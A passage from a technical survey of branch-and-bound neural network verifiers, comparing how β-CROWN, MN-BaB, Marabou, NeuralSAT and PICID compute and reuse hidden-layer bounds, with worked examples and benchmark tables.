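The proof relates β-CROWN's α and β to the multipliers in the linear program's dual, which has one multiplier for each inequality. The βs are the multipliers for the split constraints. Two inequalities bound an unstable ReLU's output from below, "at least 0" and "at least z", and α is the "at least z" multiplier's share of the sum of their multipliers. Every choice of α and β therefore corresponds to a dual solution, and the best dual solution has the same value as the linear program.

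The theorem describes the best possible α and β, which 20 gradient steps may not reach. It also implies that, while the hidden-layer bounds stay fixed, further optimizing α and β cannot raise the output bound above the linear program's. To get a higher bound than that, the verifier has to split again or tighten the hidden-layer bounds.

### Detecting contradictory splits

A linear-programming solver reports when a child's constraints contradict each other, and β-CROWN can detect this through its multipliers β. If no input satisfies the constraints, the verifier can raise the lower bound without limit by increasing β. Eventually the bound exceeds the value of f at an input the verifier has already evaluated, so the child cannot contain a minimum of f. Robustness verification needs no separate test for contradictions, because the verifier prunes the child as soon as its lower bound is positive.

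The earlier network has p = x₁ − 7x₂ + 6, q = 5x₁ − x₂ − 7 and output ReLU(p) − ReLU(q), which must be at least 0. Suppose the verifier has created the subproblem with p ≤ 0 and q ≥ 0, although no input satisfies both. The output there is −q. Plain back-substitution minimises −q over the box and returns −5, and no neuron is left to split.

With a multiplier β for p ≤ 0, the expression becomes −q + βp. Its minimum is β − 2 for β between 1/7 and 5, so the bound is 0 at β = 2 and 3 at β = 5. Increasing the multiplier for q ≥ 0 as well can raise the bound further. With multipliers of 50 for p and 9 for q, the bound is 30, and increasing both further can make it arbitrarily large.

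The verifier can still miss a contradiction if the optimisation stops too early. In this example, 20 steps at the step size above move β from 0 to at most about 0.83, which leaves the bound near −1.2. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss empty subproblems for this reason. The proof remains sound because the verifier only keeps a subproblem it could have discarded, but it may waste time splitting that subproblem further.

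Once the verifier has fixed every ReLU's phase, the objective is concave in β, so every local maximum is a global maximum. Optimizing β with a line search, which chooses the length of each step, then either converges to the exact minimum or raises the bound high enough to show that the constraints are contradictory. β-CROWN is therefore complete without solving any linear programs. Wang and colleagues add that, in practice, searches usually finish or time out before every unstable neuron has been split.

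### Optimising hidden-layer bounds too

β-CROWN can bound hidden neurons as well as f, and each of those bounds can have its own slopes α′ and multipliers β′. In the child with a ≥ 0, plain back-substitution loosened the lower limit on c from −2 to −3. Adding −β′a with any β′ from 0.5 to 1.5 restores −2.

Wang and colleagues optimise the parameters for the hidden-layer bounds together with those for the output bound, which they call joint optimisation. Each step can therefore change the triangle relaxations that the output bound uses. A linear program's triangles are fixed, so joint optimisation can produce a tighter bound than the theorem's limit.

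The child with a ≤ 0 shows how. Here ReLU(a) = 0 and c = −ReLU(b). If the bound on c uses slope α′ for b, the upper limit on c is 2α′. With slope 0 for b in the output's own backward pass, the output bound is

0.5 − 2α′/(1 + α′).

At α′ = 1 this is −0.5, the same value the linear program gives with the inherited triangle. As α′ falls, the triangle shrinks. The bound becomes positive once α′ is below 1/3 and reaches 0.5 at α′ = 0, where c is inactive. The linear program stays at −0.5 unless something else gives c a tighter upper bound.

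Joint optimisation is harder than optimising α and β for fixed bounds because the objective is generally not concave, so gradient steps may settle on a local maximum. It also involves many more variables. In a network with L hidden layers of d neurons, each hidden neuron can have a separate slope for every neuron in the earlier hidden layers and a separate multiplier for every split there, so the total is of order L²d². With five layers of 100 neurons, the lower bounds of the hidden neurons alone can use 100,000 slopes. If all the neurons in a layer share one set, the total is of order L²d, and the example needs only 1,000 slopes.

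Sharing a slope keeps bounds valid but can loosen them. Suppose a ranges from −4 to 4, and one neuron in the next layer computes ReLU(a) while another computes ReLU(a) − a. Neither value can be negative. Slope 0 proves this for the first neuron, and slope 1 for the second. With a shared slope of 1/2, the lower bound is −2 for both.

A neuron's bound uses only the split constraints in earlier layers, so even joint optimisation leaves q's bounds at −13 and 5 in the child with p ≤ 0. A method that allowed multipliers from the neuron's own layer would prove that q's neuron is inactive, because p ≤ 0 implies q ≤ q − 5p = 34x₂ − 37, which is at most −3 on the box.

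### Why the implementation inherits

β-CROWN's algorithm has a place for all of this. After each round of splits, a single line calls the joint optimisation for all the new children. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues explain that they did not use it that way. Recomputing the hidden-layer bounds in every iteration was possible, and their code supported it, but it took too much computation on the networks they tested. They therefore compute these bounds once, before the first split. In each child they update only the bounds of the split neuron.

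The β-CROWN paper acknowledges that inheriting hidden-layer bounds instead of recomputing them gives looser bounds, but says that exploring many subproblems quickly was better overall for most models. De Palma and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion with BaDNB. Their ablation remains the better evidence, because the β-CROWN appendix gives no running times or subproblem counts for recomputing the bounds.

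The root has no split constraints, so only slopes can tighten the hidden-layer bounds there. In these experiments, β therefore improved output bounds but never the bounds of other hidden neurons. The method can use α′ and β′ together in children, but its main results do not depend on this.

The choice to inherit hidden-layer bounds is understandable given how many would otherwise have to be recomputed. Wang and colleagues used batches of 1,024 on the three OVAL networks. After a first-layer split in Wide, each child has 4,296 hidden-layer bounds to update, so a batch of 1,024 such children would have 4.4 million. Joint optimisation over 20 steps would compute all of them 20 times. The same batch has only 1,024 output bounds to compute per step.

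β-CROWN's speed also makes recomputation harder to justify than it was in BaDNB. On Base, β-CROWN averaged about 0.57 milliseconds per branch, compared with 3.4 for the BaDNB version that inherits its bounds. Refreshing the hidden-layer bounds added another 3.4 milliseconds in BaDNB. If it added as much in β-CROWN, each branch would take about seven times as long, and the refresh would have to reduce the number of branches by the same factor. In BaDNB it reduced them by a factor of only 1.7. This is a rough comparison, since the hardware differed and a faster GPU would also speed up the refresh.

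Speed has diminishing returns, however. Wang and colleagues also ran β-CROWN on a single processor core, where it examined far fewer subproblems:

| Network | Hardware | Average time | Average branches | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | One core | 249.49 s | 7,886 | 4% |
| Base | GPU | 118.23 s | 208,018 | 3% |
| Wide | One core | 178.01 s | 2,750 | 4% |
| Wide | GPU | 78.32 s | 116,913 | 2% |
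| Deep | One core | 47.46 s | 41 | 0% |
| Deep | GPU | 5.69 s | 41 | 0% |

The GPU run examined 26 times as many branches on Base and 43 times as many on Wide, but solved only one more property out of 100 on Base and two more on Wide. In a full tree, 26 times as many branches adds fewer than five levels. Tighter bounds in the children might help more than another increase in speed on the few properties that still time out, but these experiments did not test that.

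β-CROWN's code is now part of α,β-CROWN, a larger verifier that won the annual competition for neural network verifiers in 2021 with the highest total score. According to *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025), it won again in 2024.

### What better root bounds contributed

On the OVAL networks, Wang and colleagues tested joint optimisation by switching it on and off, together with the optimisation of α and β. Children inherit their hidden-layer bounds in either case, so the test compares better root bounds with worse ones and does not measure the effect of recomputing bounds after splits.

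| Joint optimisation | Also optimised | Base: time | Base: timeouts | Wide: time | Wide: timeouts | Deep: time | Deep: branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | α | 233.86 s | 6% | 148.46 s | 4% | 5.77 s | 260 |
| Off | β | 174.10 s | 4% | 102.65 s | 2% | 5.73 s | 135 |
| Off | α and β | 139.83 s | 3% | 91.01 s | 2% | 5.22 s | 100 |
| On | α | 163.69 s | 4% | 149.00 s | 4% | 8.58 s | 66 |
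| On | β | 162.95 s | 4% | 89.22 s | 2% | 8.38 s | 52 |
| On | α and β | 118.23 s | 3% | 78.32 s | 2% | 5.69 s | 41 |

With both α and β, joint optimisation reduced the average time from 140 to 118 seconds on Base and from 91 to 78 seconds on Wide. On Deep it increased the time from 5.2 to 5.7 seconds, although the number of branches fell from 100 to 41. Deep's properties are so easy for β-CROWN to verify that the extra work at the root took more time than the smaller number of branches saved.

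Timeouts hide most of the gain from joint optimisation on Base and Wide. If each timeout counts as an hour, as in the other tests on these properties, the three on Base add 108 seconds to the average both with and without joint optimisation. Under that assumption, joint optimisation cut the average time on the properties β-CROWN solved from about 33 seconds to 11 on Base, and from 19 to 6 on Wide.

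The average number of branches rose from 133,346 to 208,018 on Base and from 73,713 to 116,913 on Wide. As in BaDNB's ablation, most of these branches probably come from properties that timed out, where the count depends on how fast the verifier processes branches. Tighter root bounds may have made it faster by making more neurons stable, which leaves less to optimise in each child.

Another experiment separates the effect of the hidden-layer bounds from that of the method used for the output. Wang and colleagues solved the same linear program for the output with three sets of hidden-layer bounds and no splitting, on 200 images of handwritten digits with pixel changes of up to 0.3. It proved 0.5% of the images robust with Wong and Kolter's bounds, 3.5% with CROWN's and 14% with jointly optimised ones. Jointly optimised back-substitution also proved 14% without the linear program, in 2.7 seconds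 per image instead of 40.

The size of this effect depends on the network. On one classifier of colour photographs, the linear program verified 14.5% of the images with Wong and Kolter's bounds and 21.5% with CROWN's, and joint optimisation added nothing. Splitting helped much more than better root bounds. With branch-and-bound, β-CROWN verified 70.5% of the digit images and 46.5% of the photographs.

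### Integer programming at the root

For very small networks, Wang and colleagues computed the root's hidden-layer bounds by integer programming. As in MIPplanet, 0-or-1 variables for the phases replace the triangles. To bound a single hidden neuron, the solver branches on these variables, and if it runs to the end, it finds the neuron's exact minimum or maximum over the box.

The code that Wang, Zhang and colleagues released with *β-CROWN* includes settings for four such networks, all fully connected classifiers of handwritten digits with 100 or 200 neurons per layer. The verifier first computes bounds with optimised slopes and tightens them with integer programs, then starts branch-and-bound with β-CROWN. The integer programs use 16 CPU threads, while the search runs mostly on the GPU.

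The tighter bounds helped considerably on these networks, and the solver produced them fairly quickly. Wang and colleagues say integer programming does not scale to larger networks, and they used joint optimisation for all the others. This much computation per hidden neuron is also much easier to justify at the root than in a child. With five hidden layers of 100 neurons, the root needs at most 1,000 such bounds for the whole search, whereas computing them in every child would repeat that work thousands of times.

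### Fast-and-Complete, the version without β

β-CROWN grew out of Fast-and-Complete, the verifier of Xu and colleagues, which optimises α but has no β. After a split, it sets the neuron's lower or upper bound to 0 but otherwise ignores the split constraint.

Xu and colleagues use a counterexample to prove that branch and bound is incomplete if it ignores split constraints when computing bounds. Two ReLUs receive the same input x, between −1 and 1, and the verifier must show that the first ReLU's output minus the second's is at least 0. When the first ReLU is set to inactive and the second to active, the difference is −x and the computed lower bound is −1. β-CROWN adds βx for the first ReLU's constraint, x ≤ 0. Setting β = 1 cancels x and raises the bound to 0.

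For such cases, Fast-and-Complete solves its open subproblems with linear programs once the list reaches 12,000. These programs use the hidden-layer bounds from back-substitution. If one prunes a subproblem, the verifier tries the parent next. Pruning the parent removes everything below it, so a few slow calculations can discard a large part of the tree.

It is less certain whether Fast-and-Complete recomputed hidden-layer bounds in each child or reused the parent's, because the paper never says outright. It takes up to 100 gradient steps at the root and up to 10 in each child, stopping early if the output bound becomes positive or no longer improves. The paper describes these steps as tightening the hidden-layer bounds along with the output bound, and calls this the key to its success. Taken literally, that means recomputing the hidden-layer bounds at every step in every child. But β-CROWN's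 algorithm describes the bounding of children in nearly the same words, and only its appendix explains that most of the bounds are inherited. Fast-and-Complete's algorithm is therefore weak evidence of recomputation.

Its experiments do show that quickly computed bounds help little if they are too loose. On the easy properties of Base, processing subproblems in batches with unoptimised slopes took 587 seconds on average, slower than BaBSR's 522. Optimising the slopes but handling one split at a time took 94 seconds, and combining optimised slopes with batching took 12. On Deep, the same three configurations took 2,999, 287 and 82 seconds, and BaBSR took 2,855. Optimising the slopes may have tightened the children's hidden-layer bounds, output bounds or both, so it is unclear from these times which mattered.

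The two verifiers also differ in how many slopes they optimise. According to Wang and colleagues, Fast-and-Complete uses the same slope for a neuron in every hidden-layer bound and in the output bound, so it has 500 slopes in the example with five layers of 100 neurons. They imitated Fast-and-Complete by switching off β in their own code, and found that this version performed better than the original, partly because it had more slopes to optimise.

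The ablation on the OVAL networks includes this setting, which uses joint optimisation with α only. Adding β reduced the average time from 164 to 118 seconds on Base, from 149 to 78 on Wide and from 8.6 to 5.7 on Deep. Both versions inherited the root's hidden-layer bounds, so the whole improvement came from enforcing the split constraints when bounding the output.

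## MN-BaB: multi-neuron constraints and cost-adjusted branching

BaDNB and β-CROWN save time by leaving most hidden-layer bounds unchanged after a split. MN-BaB, the verifier of Ferrari and colleagues, recomputes the bounds in every layer after the split and tightens them with constraints that involve several neurons at once. This takes more computation in each subproblem, and far more for some splits than for others. MN-BaB can account for this difference when it chooses which neuron to split.

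### Constraints on several neurons

A triangle relaxation describes one ReLU at a time, so it cannot express that two ReLUs never reach their largest outputs together. In the worked network, a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂, with both inputs between −1 and 1. ReLU(a) and ReLU(b) can each reach 2, but their sum never exceeds 2. The two triangles allow a sum of 3. A multi-neuron constraint adds the missing information:

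ReLU(a) + ReLU(b) − 2 ≤ 0.

MN-BaB uses the constraints of PRIMA, an earlier verifier. Each is a linear inequality on the inputs and outputs of several ReLUs in one layer. MN-BaB gives each constraint a multiplier γ ≥ 0 and adds the product to the expression it is carrying backwards, just as β-CROWN does with split constraints. As with β, every choice of γ gives a valid lower bound. At each ReLU layer, MN-BaB does the following:

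1. Add the multi-neuron constraints, multiplied by γ.
2. Replace the ReLU outputs by linear limits, with adjustable slopes α.
3. Add the split constraints, multiplied by β.

The multi-neuron constraints come first because they contain ReLU outputs, which the second step removes.

Ferrari and colleagues use this procedure for the hidden neurons as well as the output, and adjust α, β and γ by gradient steps. Suppose a neuron in the next layer has the input e = 2.5 − ReLU(a) − ReLU(b). The triangles alone bound e between −0.5 and 2.5, so the neuron is unstable. With the constraint added, the lower bound is γ − 0.5 for any γ from 0 to 1. At γ = 1, the two ReLU outputs cancel before the verifier has to relax them, and the lower bound is 0.5. The neuron is then stable, and the verifier no longer needs a triangle for it.

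### Sharing parameters within a layer

Each hidden neuron needs a lower and an upper bound, and each bound could have its own α, β and γ. A network with 10,340 hidden neurons would then need 20,680 sets of parameters. To save memory, MN-BaB uses one set for all the lower bounds in a layer and another for all the upper bounds. With six hidden layers, that leaves 12 sets.

Sharing loosens bounds when neurons in the same layer need different values. The β-CROWN section showed this for slopes, and the same happens with γ. Suppose the layer containing e also has a neuron with input g = ReLU(a) + ReLU(b), which is never negative. The lower bound on g is −2γ, which is 0 when γ = 0. Proving that e is never negative requires γ ≥ 0.5, which lowers the bound on g to −1 or less, so no shared γ makes both neurons stable. The verifier could avoid this loss by keeping the best value each bound reaches during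 the optimisation, since all of these values are valid bounds.

Ferrari and colleagues do not measure how much sharing loosens their bounds. auto_LiRPA, the library that α,β-CROWN uses for its bounds, offers the same sharing for slopes, and its documentation, *Bound Options*, describes the resulting bounds as slightly looser. The option is off by default. The library also keeps the hidden-layer bounds fixed by default and optimises only those of the last layer, so it has less need to save memory.

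### Which bounds a child recomputes

After a split in layer k, MN-BaB recomputes the bounds from layer k + 1 onwards and reuses those in layers 1 to k. The split neuron keeps its old bounds l and u, because the verifier records its new phase separately.

MN-BaB's back-substitution would not use the new split constraint in layers 1 to k, so it misses any narrowing of the bounds there, such as for q in the earlier example.

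A multi-neuron constraint can make up for some of the loss. In that example, ReLU(q) ≤ 5ReLU(p) holds on the whole input box. If MN-BaB has this constraint when it bounds the output ReLU(p) − ReLU(q), the constraint forces ReLU(q) to be 0 in the child with p ≤ 0. The output bound is then 0, compared with about −2.8 from the old triangle and the split constraint.

The layer of the split also affects how many subproblems fit on the GPU. Two of the test networks, ResNet6-A and ResNet6-B, have the same six hidden layers, but MN-BaB uses different batch sizes for them:

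| Layer of the split | Neurons in the layer | Hidden-layer bounds to recompute | Batch size, ResNet6-A | Batch size, ResNet6-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,096 | 12,488 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 2,048 | 8,392 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 2,048 | 4,296 | 8 | 32 |
| 4 | 1,024 | 2,248 | 12 | 64 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 200 | 16 | 128 |
| 6 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 256 |

(The paper lists a stride of 1 for the first convolution, but its total of 10,340 ReLUs requires a stride of 2, which gives these layer sizes.) After a first-layer split, only four subproblems fit in a batch. β-CROWN, which inherits its bounds, used batches of 1,024, though on different networks (OVAL) and different hardware.

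### Dividing the score by the work

Most branching rules rank neurons by how much a split should improve the output bound. According to *Closing the Loop*, the default in α,β-CROWN is k-FSB, a version of BaDNB's rule. Ranking by improvement alone is reasonable if the verifier inherits its hidden-layer bounds, because every split then requires about the same work. For example, *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) updates only the bounds of the neurons it splits, and its branching rule estimates only the improvement.

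MN-BaB's cost-adjusted branching (CAB) divides each score by the estimated work of the split and chooses the neuron with the highest result. For a split in layer k, the estimate is

cost(k) = Σ 2dᵢCᵢ, summed over i = k + 1, …, L.

Here layer L is the output, dᵢ is the number of neurons in layer i, and Cᵢ is the number of operations needed to carry one neuron's expression from layer i back to the input. The factor of 2 covers the lower and upper bounds. Each fully connected layer on the way back adds the number of entries in its weight matrix to Cᵢ. Each ReLU layer adds its number of neurons plus its number of multi-neuron constraints.

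For a convolutional layer, the formula adds the number of neurons times the square of the kernel width. This leaves out the number of channels, so the estimate is rough.

This example uses the earlier network with five hidden layers of 100 neurons and counts only the matrix products. One candidate in layer 1 has a score of 0.6, and another in layer 4 has a score of 0.4.

| Layer of the candidate | Score | Multiplications | Score per million multiplications |
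|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 20.1 million | 0.030 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 8.1 million | 0.049 |

The unadjusted rule splits the neuron in layer 1, while CAB splits the one in layer 4. Suppose that the scores equal the improvement in the output bound, that the bound must rise by 1.2, and that all further splits resemble the first. The unadjusted rule then needs two levels of splits, or six child subproblems, which take 121 million multiplications in total. CAB needs three levels and 14 children, but these take only 113 million.

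CAB can also favour later layers too strongly, because it counts only the work in the next two children, and a weaker split leads to a deeper tree. If the candidate in layer 4 had a score of 0.3, CAB would still choose it, but the tree would need four levels and 30 children, or 243 million multiplications. A candidate in layer 5 has an estimated cost of only 0.1 million, so CAB would choose it unless the candidate in layer 1 had a score more than 201 times as high. Ferrari and colleagues acknowledge that the true cost includes the effect on all later steps, but found the immediate cost to be a good substitute.

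CAB works with any branching score. Besides BaBSR's, Ferrari and colleagues test a new one, the Active Constraint Score (ACS), which scores a neuron by how strongly the bound depends on the multi-neuron constraints that contain it. ACS multiplies the constraints' coefficients for the neuron's input and output by the multipliers γ and adds the absolute values of the results. In the example with e, the neurons with inputs a and b each score 1 when γ = 1. Bounding the subproblem already produces these multipliers, so ACS needs no extra backward pass.

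### The ablation

ResNet6-A and ResNet6-B classify CIFAR-10 photographs. Ferrari and colleagues trained both on images altered by an attack, with pixel changes of up to 4/255 for A and 8/255 for B. Training with smaller changes makes A more accurate than B (84% against 79%) but harder to verify. The ablation uses the first 100 test images, allows pixel changes of up to 1/255 and sets a limit of 600 seconds per image. An attack showed that at most 75 of these images could be verified on A and 71 on B.

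| Network | Score | Multi-neuron constraints | Verified without CAB | Verified with CAB | Average time without CAB | Average time with CAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | BaBSR | No | 42 | 46 | 247.1 s | 219.3 s |
| A | BaBSR | Yes | 47 | 48 | 212.8 s | 202.7 s |
| A | ACS | Yes | 51 | 55 | 186.4 s | 170.7 s |
| B | BaBSR | No | 61 | 63 | 78.3 s | 64.9 s |
| B | BaBSR | Yes | 63 | 65 | 65.5 s | 51.1 s |
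| B | ACS | Yes | 65 | 67 | 52.0 s | 37.8 s |

In all six comparisons, CAB verified one to four more images and reduced the average time, by 5% to 11% on A and by 17% to 27% on B. The gains in verified images are small for a sample of 100, but they are probably not due to chance because they appear in every comparison.

Timeouts make the averages hard to interpret. If every undecided image took the full 600 seconds, the two extra images that CAB verified with ACS on B could account for up to 12 of the 14 seconds saved. Ferrari and colleagues also compare the times property by property and find that CAB was faster on every one, with an average speedup of around 50%. ETH SRI, which developed MN-BaB, describes the same result in a blog post as a 50% reduction in verification time. That would be a larger gain, since a 50% speedup reduces the time by only a third.

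With BaBSR's score, CAB without multi-neuron constraints verified 46 images on A and 63 on B, about the same as the constraints without CAB (47 and 63), in similar average times. The amount of recomputation a split causes is therefore worth considering when choosing which neuron to split.

It is less clear why CAB helps. Splits in later layers require fewer new bounds, but they also allow larger batches, which the cost formula ignores. They may also produce smaller trees, as splitting c before a did in the worked network. Subproblem counts would help separate these explanations, but the paper reports only times for CAB. If the count rose while the time fell, the gain would have to come from less work per subproblem.

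Ferrari and colleagues also say that CAB is particularly effective with ACS and multi-neuron constraints, because the work per split then varies more. The results for B support this, since the time CAB saves rises from 17% to 22% with the constraints and to 27% when ACS is added. On A, however, CAB saved the most time without the constraints.

The paper does give subproblem counts for the other two components. For properties that needed branching, multi-neuron constraints reduced the number of subproblems needed to reach the same output bound by two to three orders of magnitude. Replacing BaBSR's score with ACS reduced it by another one to two orders of magnitude. Average times fell far less, partly because properties that time out either way dominate the averages. With BaBSR's score and no CAB, adding the constraints reduced the average time by 14% on A and 16% on B.

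These reductions do not measure the value of recomputing bounds after a split. Multi-neuron constraints tighten the hidden-layer bounds at the root, those at the children, and the output bound, and the ablation switches all three effects on or off together. Before any branching, the constraints raised the number of verified images from 30 to 39 on A and from 58 to 61 on B. Every version that branches also recomputes the later layers' bounds, so the ablation does not test MN-BaB with inherited bounds.

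### Comparisons with β-CROWN

The closest available comparison is with β-CROWN, which normally inherits its hidden-layer bounds. In Ferrari and colleagues' tests, β-CROWN verified 52 images on ResNet6-A and 67 on ResNet6-B, averaging 263 and 106 seconds. Without multi-neuron constraints, MN-BaB was faster on average but verified fewer images, even with CAB (46 and 63). With the constraints, ACS and CAB, MN-BaB verified 55 and 67, averaging 171 and 38 seconds. Recomputation alone therefore does not explain MN-BaB's lead. The two programs also differ in their branching rules and in how they share parameters, so it is unclear from this comparison whether recomputation helped or hurt.

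MN-BaB did less well on several smaller networks in tests reported by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*. On four CIFAR-10 networks, it verified 35% to 49% of the images, compared with 41.5% to 50.5% for β-CROWN, and took about 3 to 12 times as long. It verified the same share as β-CROWN on one network and a smaller share on the other three.

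Their own verifier, GCP-CROWN, adds even more general constraints to β-CROWN. An integer-programming solver derives these constraints at the root, and they remain valid in every subproblem. GCP-CROWN verified more images than MN-BaB on all four networks. Since GCP-CROWN builds on β-CROWN's code, this result suggests that a verifier can benefit from constraints on several neurons without recomputing its hidden-layer bounds after each split.

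α,β-CROWN, which by then included GCP-CROWN, won the 2022 verification competition, and MN-BaB came second. According to Müller, Brix and colleagues (2022), in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*, the competition version of MN-BaB could also tighten individual neurons' bounds with integer programs. Its developers chose between several modes by hand for each benchmark, so its ranking does not measure the published method alone.

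Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, generate multi-neuron constraints only for a small set of neurons, which they choose with existing branching scores. These scores identify neurons whose relaxations are too loose, so the verifier can try to tighten them before it splits. With this method, the verifier Marabou solved 49% more robustness queries on fully connected digit classifiers and reduced running time by 17%.

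## Marabou and NeuralSAT: tightening bounds to deduce the phases of other ReLUs

MN-BaB recomputes hidden-layer bounds mainly to tighten its relaxations. Verifiers derived from Boolean satisfiability (SAT) solvers also use the recomputed bounds to deduce ReLU phases. They treat each ReLU's phase as a true-or-false variable, decide one variable at a time, and backtrack when a decision leads to a contradiction. If the bounds computed after a decision show that another neuron is stable, its phase is fixed and the verifier doesn't need to try the opposite one. Planet did this earlier with interval bounds, while Marabou and NeuralSAT use tighter methods.

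### What Marabou runs after a split

Marabou is the successor to Reluplex and runs on CPUs. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) lists seven ways Marabou can tighten bounds, including interval propagation, back-substitution, linear programs and integer programs. By default, Marabou uses back-substitution each time the search reaches a new subproblem. It starts from the latest bounds and passes any improvements straight to the search. The linear and integer programs are optional and need an external solver.

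Marabou then looks for a counterexample with a simplex-based solver, which tries to reduce the total amount by which the current values violate the ReLU equations. For each ReLU with input z and output y, Marabou adds a variable for y − z, which is never negative. An upper bound of 0 on this variable makes the ReLU active, and an upper bound of 0 on y makes it inactive. A split therefore changes only bounds and adds no equations. Wu and colleagues found that this more than halved the simplex solver's running time.

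Backtracking also becomes simpler, because Marabou stores bounds and phases with their depth in the search. When it returns to an earlier subproblem, it drops the tighter bounds, which might not hold there, and restores the bounds from that depth without recomputing them.

Back-substitution can miss a split's effects on other neurons in the same layer, but Marabou can also derive bounds from individual equations. In the earlier network with p = x₁ − 7x₂ + 6 and q = 5x₁ − x₂ − 7, the decision p ≤ 0 narrows the input box. The equation for q then gives an upper bound of about −2.7, so q's neuron is inactive.

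### One decision in NeuralSAT

Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, introduce NeuralSAT, which combines SAT search with the bounding library that α,β-CROWN uses. After each decision, NeuralSAT does the following:

1. Check with a linear program whether any input satisfies the phases fixed so far.
2. Use the same program to narrow the limits on the inputs.
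3. Compute new bounds for the hidden neurons and the output from the narrower input box.
4. If the output bound rules out a counterexample, record a contradiction. Otherwise, fix the phase of every neuron that the new bounds show to be stable.

They illustrate this with a network whose inputs are x₁ between −1 and 1 and x₂ between −2 and 2. Its two hidden neurons have input values

v = −0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1 and w = x₁ + x₂ − 1,

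and its output is y = ReLU(w) − ReLU(v) − 1. The property is y ≤ 0, so NeuralSAT looks for an input where y is positive. At the root its upper bound on y is 1, so it has to make a decision.

NeuralSAT first makes w's neuron inactive. Then y = −ReLU(v) − 1, which is at most −1, so this subproblem contains no counterexample. The contradiction depends on a single decision, so NeuralSAT learns that w's neuron must be active. It undoes the decision and continues with w ≥ 0, which requires x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1. Since x₁ is at most 1, x₂ cannot be negative, and the lower bound on v rises from −0.5 to 0.5. NeuralSAT deduces that v's neuron is active too. Now y = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 3, which is at most −0.5. This is another contradiction, and no decision remains to undo, so the property holds.

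The neurons with inputs v and w are in the same layer, so a verifier that recomputes bounds only in later layers would leave v unstable. NeuralSAT detects the effect because it narrows the input box before it computes the bounds. A verifier that optimises its slopes would not need deduction or splitting to prove this property, because back-substitution with slope 2/3 for v gives y ≤ 0 at the root.

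Duong and colleagues report that deducing phases from the bounds adds about 4% to the running time on average, with a median of 2%. These figures probably leave out the time spent computing the bounds, which NeuralSAT also uses to check the output, so they are a poor guide to how long recomputing the bounds takes.

### What a learned conflict saves

Tighter bounds hold only in the subproblem where the verifier computed them and in its descendants, but a contradiction between phases can hold throughout the search. Suppose a verifier has split an unrelated neuron with input t, and in the child with t ≥ 0 it discovers that p ≤ 0 and q ≥ 0 contradict each other. The bounds from that child do not apply in the child with t ≤ 0, so a verifier without learned conflicts would have to derive the contradiction again. A verifier that has recorded the conflict can skip computing bounds and make q's neuron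 inactive as soon as it decides p ≤ 0, or p's neuron active if it decides q ≥ 0 first.

This works only if the verifier leaves t out of the conflict. If it recorded all three decisions, the conflict would never apply in the other child. PICID (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025), a verifier that connects Marabou to a SAT solver, identifies the relevant decisions from a proof of the contradiction. Each proof is a weighted sum of equations, and the current bounds make that sum impossible to satisfy. For p and q, the sum is the earlier equation q − 5p = 34x₂ − 37. Its right-hand side is always negative, but p ≤ 0 and q ≥ 0 require the left-hand side to be at least 0. The proof never uses the decision on t, so the conflict contains only the phases of p and q. If a proof relies on a bound that Marabou deduced earlier, PICID traces that bound back to the decisions behind it.

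Learned conflicts also let a verifier undo several decisions at once. In an example from Duong and colleagues, the third decision makes neuron 5 inactive, the sixth makes neuron 1 active, and these two phases lead to a contradiction. NeuralSAT learns that they cannot occur together, returns directly to the third decision and makes neuron 1 inactive. Changing only the fifth decision could have led to the same contradiction again.

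On their largest network, with 62,464 neurons, the learned conflicts contained 16 phases on average, and a conflict of that length rules out 2^62,448 combinations. The actual benefit is smaller, because the root bounds already rule out every combination that gives a stable neuron the wrong phase.

### Tests of learned conflicts

Isac and colleagues compared PICID with a version of Marabou that produces the same kind of proof but learns no conflicts. Both ran on ordinary processors, with a limit of 90 minutes per property on ACAS Xu and MNIST_FC and 30 minutes on the other two benchmarks. The times below cover only the properties that every tested configuration proved.

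| Benchmark | Proved by Marabou | Proved by PICID | Average time, Marabou | Average time, PICID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 82 | 95 | 522 s | 226 s |
| CERSYVE | 7 | 8 | 174 s | 64 s |
| SafeNLP | 202 | 246 | 94 s | 19 s |
| MNIST_FC | 165 | 209 | 343 s | 75 s |

PICID was 2.3 to 5 times faster, but learned conflicts may not account for all of the speedup, because PICID also chooses its splits differently, combining Marabou's branching rule with one from SAT solvers. *Learning to Split* reports reductions of 6% to 56% in Marabou's average time on ACAS Xu networks from changing only the branching rule. PICID's reduction on ACAS Xu was 57%.

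PICID also avoids symbolic bounding methods such as back-substitution, because detailed proofs for them are hard to produce. Learned conflicts might save less time in a verifier that can detect more contradictions from its bounds alone.

Evidence from NeuralSAT is also indirect. Duong and colleagues tested restarts, which discard the current decisions but keep the learned conflicts, on 60 hard problems with a 30-minute limit for each. NeuralSAT solved 58 problems with up to three restarts and 38 without any. Some of the gain might come from finding a better order of splits, because a restart also makes NeuralSAT try a different order, and they did not test restarts without learned conflicts.

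Conflicts can remain useful after a verification run ends, because a combination of phases that is impossible in one input region is also impossible in any smaller region inside it. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* uses this in Marabou to search for the largest pixel change that a digit classifier can withstand. Reusing conflicts from larger regions reduced the average time from 316 to 234 seconds and raised the number of images solved from 160 to 185 out of 1,000. In a second test, which repeatedly split the input region, the average time fell from 84 to 44 seconds. The inherited conflicts in that test pruned a subproblem or fixed a phase only 1.7 times per task on average, so a few early deductions can apparently save a lot of work.

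### Stabilising neurons with integer programs

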